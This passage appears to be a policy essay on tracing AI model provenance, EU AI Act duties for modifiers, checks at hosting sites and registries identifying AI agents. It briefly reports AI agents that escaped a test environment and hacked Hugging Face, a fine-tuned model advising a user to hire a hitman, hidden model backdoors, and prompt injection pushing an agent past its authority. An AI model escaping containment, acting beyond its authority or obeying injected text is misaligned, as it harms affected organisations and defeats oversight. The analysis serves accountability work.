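Nikolić's team tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When the test reported a parent, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the descendants. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. In the larger of the two collections tested, 383 of 531 models were descendants. Where descendants are rarer, a larger share of the test's positive results would be wrong.

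The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. Two medical models may give similar answers because their developers used similar data, and badly chosen controls can make ordinary similarity look suspicious. Heavy fine-tuning or a change of architecture can hide the fact that one model was derived from another. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the modifier wasn't trying to evade the test, which a company avoiding registration might well do. A positive result is a good reason to demand a company's training records, but it is too weak to justify a fine by itself.

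### Cursor's Composer and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer discovered this within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program on their own computer and finding "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the model's internal name. Cursor quickly blocked this kind of inspection.

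Both companies confirmed the connection. A Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post (reproduced in Willison, 2026) and described Kimi K2.5 as the model's "foundation". According to the post, Cursor used it through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. *A technical report on Composer 2*, an article by Rush on Cursor's website, now names the base model too.

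So Cursor didn't steal the model, and the omission concerned what it told customers, not whether it had registered. The case still shows how easily a model's origin can go unnoticed. A careless label revealed it, but a provenance test might have missed it because Cursor had modified the model much more heavily than ordinary fine-tuning does. Cursor told reporters that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that training as continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success or failure at tasks.

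A regulator could ask companies to list each model's parent model and the parent's registration identifier in the register. This would take a company almost no effort, because it knows which model it started from. If the company gave a false answer, the regulator would also have a specific violation to punish.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a general-purpose model before becoming the provider of a new one. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) proposed that this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

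Composer 2 passes this test easily. If Cursor's training took three-quarters of the total computing power, it used three times as much as the original model's training, or nine times the threshold. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says its additional training made up 85% of the total, or about 5.7 times the original. Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions for models that lack significant generality. That may be hard to show when the original model was general-purpose.

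Modification could also push a model past 10²⁵ training operations, where the duty to notify the Commission begins, even if its parent was below that level. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2 took about four times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5, so it would pass 10²⁵ if Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach 2.5 × 10²⁴ after about 13 trillion tokens of training, a plausible amount for a model of this kind. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, so the parent's share probably counts. Whether Cursor has notified the Commission is unconfirmed.

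If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The limit can therefore depend, oddly, on whether the developer discloses the figure. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and its developer published the figure, a modifier could use 3 × 10²⁴ before becoming a provider. If the developer kept the figure secret, the limit could be about 3.3 × 10²², or 90 times lower.

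The bigger weakness is that the test measures how much computing power the modifier used rather than how the model changed. Hadfield cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a publicly available model on insecure computer code taught it to write such code and also led it to advise a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Such fine-tuning can use a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission calls its threshold indicative and accepts that few modifications currently reach it, so a regulator that relied on it alone would miss small changes with serious effects.

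A company that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The notice gives the estimated computing power to two significant figures and explains the estimate. Below the threshold, the original provider stays responsible, except possibly when the modifier sells the model under its own name, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

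A company can become a model's provider even without modifying it. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the provider. A business should therefore read the licence before using a downloaded model in a European product.

The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. So far the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. That can work with a well-known developer, but someone who modifies a model and conceals its origin is unlikely to take part.

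### The AI Act's open-source exceptions

The Act relaxes several duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Exempt | Required |
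| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Notification to the Commission | Not required | Required |

To qualify, the developer must publish both the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The licence can't ban commercial use or require companies with many users to get a separate licence. The developer also can't charge for access or offer the model only on its own ad-funded website.

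The Commission argues that open-source models help research and are already fairly transparent. That is reasonable for a small model, but the exemptions also remove some of the evidence a checker would want. A foreign developer may have no EU representative to contact, and a company in the UK or EU that uses the model may receive no documents showing where the model came from.

Licences could fill part of this gap. The Commission accepts terms that require credit to the original developer, so a developer could probably keep the exemptions while requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to quote the original's registration identifier. Somebody would still have to enforce that requirement, since VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had initially met the attribution terms in Kimi's licence.

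Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists separate exceptions for finished systems and their components. These don't exempt high-risk systems, so the provider of an open-source hiring tool would still have to register it in the EU database once that duty applies.

### Should internal use require a check?

Suppose an insurer in Ohio downloads the Lyon model to summarise claims, without buying anything or offering the model to anyone else. Hadfield asks whether such a business should have to check the model's registration, and answers that it depends on the risks. She also writes that open-weight models don't currently count as frontier models because they are "considerably smaller than GPT4".

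That claim looks out of date. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, and VentureBeat judged it competitive with the world's best models on tests of multi-step tasks. An exact comparison is impossible because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

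Open models can still trail the best closed ones even if they are bigger than GPT-4. In May 2026, Epoch AI reportedly put the gap at about four months, which would give a regulator little time to act. If a closed developer disclosed a dangerous capability in January, an open model might have it by May, and suspending the closed model would no longer stop people from using the capability.

A register based on computing power might not cover the open model Kimi K2.5. By the same estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the model would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it almost certainly used far fewer.

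Whether the insurer should have to check depends on who is in danger. If the worry is that criminals will use the model to break into computer networks, requiring insurers to check won't stop them, because the criminals won't check. If the model itself has a fault, such as a hidden backdoor that lets an attacker control it, the insurer could be harmed. A status check would then warn the insurer, as a product recall notice does. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their test in a similar way, to find which of an organisation's models descend from a faulty one.

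Regulators should probably require a check only from companies that use a downloaded model for important decisions or critical services. These companies could look the model up in the register once, keep its hash, and subscribe to the regulator's list of suspended models. Others could do the same voluntarily. A regulator would rarely discover a breach of this rule from outside the company, so it would depend on inspections and tips from employees.

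European law already covers some models that developers keep in-house. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that only downloads a model already on the EU market doesn't become its provider by using it internally.

### Checks at hosting sites

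Hosting sites such as Hugging Face are the closest thing open models have to an app store. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer that uploads it, not the site. Uploading a model to a public site for the first time can count as putting it on the EU market, but the guidelines don't require the site to check whether the developer has notified anyone. It is unconfirmed whether Hugging Face asks about registration.

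A site could ask uploaders for a registration identifier or a statement that they don't need one, and for the name of any parent model. It could show the answers beside the download button. It could also compare each upload with the hashes of suspended models. These steps would cost little, but they would work mainly on people who are honest or careless. Uploaders can lie about the parent, and the compressed Lyon model would pass the hash check.

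The site can read the number of parameters from each uploaded file and let small models through automatically, so it would only need to ask about a few very large uploads. By the usual estimate, a developer would have to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the site could safely assume that a model of that size had used fewer. Open-source developers could reasonably object to checking every upload, because most are small experiments by students, volunteers and researchers, which no frontier law covers.

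Critics can also object that a private company shouldn't decide which research the public may see. A site that feared fines would probably remove anything doubtful, including lawful models from people who couldn't afford a lawyer. The law could prevent most of this by requiring the site to show users when a registration is missing and report it, but to remove a model only when a regulator orders it to. The uploader would need a quick way to appeal.

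Asking for the identity of everyone who downloads a model would be more intrusive. The Commission lets open-source developers verify users for safety and security, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. They must use the personal data strictly for security, or they may lose the open-source exemptions. A record of who downloaded a model could help a regulator warn users about a dangerous fault. But it would also show who studies which models, which some researchers would have good reason to fear. It would also miss everyone who got a copy from someone else.

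The hardest objection to checks at large sites is that developers can go elsewhere. Anyone can put the weights on their own website or share them directly between computers, and a strict site would lose uploads to a lax one. Checks at large sites would still reach many ordinary businesses, which have little reason to download a model from an unknown source. But these checks would do very little to stop a developer from releasing an unregistered model anonymously.

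## Can an AI agent carry proof of who is responsible for it?

An AI agent could carry an identifier that leads back to the person or company responsible for it, as a number plate leads back to a car's owner. The basic techniques exist, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) wrote in August that the infrastructure to identify and track agents was still missing. Even a working identifier wouldn't show that the agent had done what they asked.

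An agent takes a general instruction, plans the steps and carries them out with tools, for example by sending emails or agreeing contracts. A supplier that receives an order from an agent may not know who sent it, which company runs the agent or which model it uses. New York's register wouldn't help much, because it lists only large developers, and the agent's deployer may be a small business such as a florist.

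Hadfield compares agents with companies. Anyone who sues a company needs its name and an address for the court papers, so states require companies to register both. The agents of mid-2025 mostly avoided the problem of identifying who was responsible, because users had to enter their own name and card details for each purchase. An agent that works alone for days lacks that safeguard.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that finding out who is responsible for an agent can depend on the operator coming forward. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had hacked into part of its systems, and five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)). A less visible operator might have kept quiet. An identifier wouldn't have stopped the attack, because an agent that is breaking in doesn't have to present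 one. Identifiers are useful only where the other party can refuse to deal with agents that don't have them.

### A pseudonym with a real name behind it

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's proposal came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. It would work as follows:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a legal person, called its principal.
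2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which doesn't reveal who the principal is.
3. The registry also holds a profile of the agent.
4. Anyone dealing with the agent decides how much of this to check.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal process can force disclosure of the principal's name, which a neutral third party may hold in escrow until then.

In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each business sees a different identifier for the same customer. A pharmacy and a bank then couldn't compare identifiers to find out that they had dealt with the same agent.

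The profile would name the principal and describe what the agent may do and who authorised it. It would also include an "agent bill of materials" listing the underlying models, the tests they have been through and the agent's provider. This list could connect agents to the registers of developers and models, for example by quoting a model's registration identifier where the register issues one (New York's does not).

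### Opening a bank account

Suppose a florist in Albany asks an agent to open a current account for her company and tells it not to borrow. The table shows what the bank would learn from each check.

| What the bank checks | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whatever the agent enters in the form | Whether any of it is true |
| The identifier exists | A registry has tied the agent to some legal person | Who that person is |
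| Model and provider | Which model the agent is supposed to use, and who supplies the agent | Whether that model is the one running |
| Authorisation | The florist's company allowed a current account and no loans | Whether the agent will keep to that |
| Principal | The name of the florist's company | How carefully the registry verified it |

The bank has to go to the last row because it must verify who its customers are, so the pseudonym gives the florist almost no privacy there. The pseudonym is better suited to smaller deals. If the agent orders $200 of ribbon, the wholesaler only needs to know that somebody can be found if the payment fails.

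Finding out who is responsible could be slow, though. If the wholesaler needs a court order to learn the florist's name, it will probably write off the $200. A registry would need a cheaper procedure for small claims. For example, it could forward the complaint to the florist and disclose the name only if the florist doesn't respond.

All these checks depend on the registry, but the proposal doesn't explain how a registry would confirm that a principal is real and has agreed to be responsible. A registry that accepted any name would have the same problem as Companies House before its reforms. The agent would also need to prove that it holds a secret key, as a website does.

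Hadfield and colleagues argue that the system needs no new law or government body and could start with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. They don't report a trial of it.

### Should the bank have to check?

The August proposal makes verification optional, but earlier in 2026 Hadfield argued that anyone doing business with an agent should be legally required to verify its registration. A regulator could then use the same off-switch she proposed for models if an agent broke the law or its training didn't meet the rules. If verification is optional, an agent that has lost its registration can still do business with anyone who doesn't check.

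Hadfield also argued that private registries aren't enough, because they can manage only the relationships between their members and the parties to a deal. If the florist's agent crashed a rival's website by sending it too many requests, the rival would have no contract with anyone involved. The August proposal would let third parties ask the registry to trace an agent, but a private registry might be in another country or go out of business.

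The two plans are closer than they look, because the August article also suggests that agents could have to show identification before higher-risk activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A sensible compromise is to make checks a legal duty for a short list of such activities and optional for low-risk purchases such as ribbon. A duty covering every purchase would make small shops responsible for inspecting software they don't understand.

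Strict checks at banks could push some agents towards cryptocurrencies, which lack a built-in way to identify users or reverse payments. Hadfield and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human explicitly approves. This training would help with agents from careful companies but not with one that a criminal had modified.

### Making sure someone can pay

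Identifying the person responsible for an AI agent does little to help a victim get compensation if that person has no money. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration that address both identity and ability to pay. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with legal protections as a reward for joining. Full registration requires a surety bond, under which a third party promises to pay if the registrant doesn't, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

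Werbach borrows from company law, including limited liability as an incentive and courts' power to disregard it when someone abuses it. He expects registration to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, so that the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. The florist's bank might accept standard registration for a current account but ask for full registration before letting an agent move large sums.

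The middle tier looks risky. If it limits the owner's liability before requiring a bond, a victim could be worse off than if the agent had never registered. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the owner's liability only when the agent has a bond or insurance.

A similar concern applies to plans to make agents legal persons that can sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a type of company that people would own but only agents would operate, and that a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July. The register entry for such an agent could lead to a company with no money. Hadfield accepts that agents that are legal persons would have to hold assets or insurance.

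### Senator Warner's bill

The most detailed US proposal for a government register is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The bill doesn't appear to have moved since, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

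The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, which would have to let the agent do what the user could do. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

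The fullest version of the rules is in the June discussion draft, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), although the July text may differ in places. Providers must register before their agents use a platform's interface, and the FTC may let them register by self-attestation (vouching for themselves). The FTC or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't specify whether the agent can work in the meantime. If it can, a dishonest provider could be on the register for almost six months before anyone examined it.

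Warner's office described this as a registry for "trusted AI agents" in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), but the draft registers providers, so one entry could cover millions of agents. The draft also counts the florist as a provider if she runs an agent on her own computer only for herself, so she would have to register.

A platform may turn away an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but the draft doesn't require it to. The FTC can remove a provider that breaks its duties to users, such as protecting their data and following their directions. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.

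The draft applies only to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, which very few banks have. It doesn't require the FTC to publish the list of registered providers, so the ribbon wholesaler might have no way to look up a provider. It also doesn't require a provider to name the model behind its agent, though the FTC sets the terms of registration and could probably ask for the name.

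The bill is unlikely to pass. Warner's similar ACCESS Act of 2019 did not pass, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, prefers to use existing law and suggested in September that developers should be liable for what their agents do, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

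Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy also favour liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, and to developers that fail to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Registration would complement liability, because prosecutors have to identify an operator before they can charge it.

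### Standards for identifying agents

Warner's draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify open standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status, or to write model standards if none exist. The standards would also cover how to limit an agent's authority, withdraw it immediately, and record what the agent did. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that NIST could draw on work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet Identity Workshop and the engineering association IEEE.

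Some of the parts are already in development. In 2025, the IETF set up a group to standardise how automated programs sign their requests to websites. Such a signature can identify the company that runs an agent, but not necessarily the customer who sent it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, records the customer's instructions in signed "mandates" that others can verify. The bank would need both kinds of evidence, and a registry to connect them to a legal person.

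A House bill from September 2026, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct NIST to write standards for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents on an organisation's network. A hospital could use them to find an agent that a supplier had installed without telling it. One of the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, compared it to a driver's licence for every agent, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. That comparison oversells the bill, because a driver's licence is compulsory and the bill would mainly produce standards, guidelines and best practices.

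### Copies, splits and mergers

An operator can copy an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another, which isn't possible with a person. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that record an agent's ancestry and permissions and work whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't explain how these would work.

A registry couldn't easily handle a new application for every agent that lasts 20 milliseconds. The florist's agent could instead sign a short-lived credential for each helper agent it creates, giving the helper no more authority than it has itself. Anyone could follow the signatures back to the registered agent, as with website certificates, and cancelling that agent's registration would cancel its helpers' credentials too. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has tested this with large numbers of short-lived agents.

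Exact copies are harder to control because they can share the same key. If the florist lets her agent spend $500 and someone makes ten copies, the copies could spend $5,000 in total before anyone noticed. The limit works only if someone, such as her bank, tracks all the copies' spending in a single account.

When two agents with different owners merge, it may be unclear who is responsible for the resulting agent. The safest rule would be to treat it as a new agent that can't act until at least one owner has registered it and accepted responsibility.

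Warner's draft avoids some of this by registering the provider, whose name stays the same however many copies of an agent it runs. But the registry entry then can't show which copy placed an order. The draft also bans an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed, and it requires the second agent to owe the user the same duties.

### What the registry would know

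The operator of a central registry could learn a lot about people from queries about their agents. If a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a bank all looked up the same agent, the operator could infer that its owner was ill, separating and short of money, even if none of the three knew about the others. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend collecting little data and setting clear rules about who may use it and why.

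Their data escrow would keep the most sensitive information away from ordinary queries, but whoever held it would be an attractive target for hackers. The agent could also carry a short-lived status token, like those suggested for API calls, so the clinic wouldn't have to contact the registry. Werbach's plan to keep the register on a blockchain needs particular care, because deleting personal data from a blockchain is very difficult.

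Privacy can also conflict with tracing. Warner's draft requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions and give them to the user on request, except any the user has told the agent to delete. This exception is reasonable for someone who doesn't want a shopping history, but a fraudster could use it to delete evidence of what an agent did on their instructions. A better rule would let users delete most records but require sealed copies of payment and contract records to be kept for a fixed period.

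### When the agent exceeds its authority

Suppose the florist's agent opens the account and also accepts a $20,000 overdraft. It may have misread her instructions, made some other error, or followed a prompt injection, which is text on a web page that the agent mistakes for an order from its user. The agent still has a genuine identifier and the florist's company as its principal.

If the bank's software had checked the authorisation in the agent's profile, it could have refused the overdraft because the agent wasn't allowed to borrow. This works for clear limits such as an amount of money or a type of account. It works much less well for an instruction like "book a good hotel in New York", Davis Wright Tremaine's example. The agent might choose a room that costs far more than the user expected, and no profile can list everything a person would consider unreasonable.

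Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't allocate losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when a properly identified agent acts without authority. Under the June draft, a working group of federal agencies would develop proposals for addressing harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

A fair starting point would be to make the bank bear the loss if it could have checked the agent's authority and didn't. If it checked and the profile allowed the overdraft, the florist's company would owe the money, but could recover it from the agent's provider if the provider's software was at fault. Businesses would then have a reason to check in proportion to what they could lose, and wholesalers wouldn't be fined for small sales, such as ribbon, to unknown agents.
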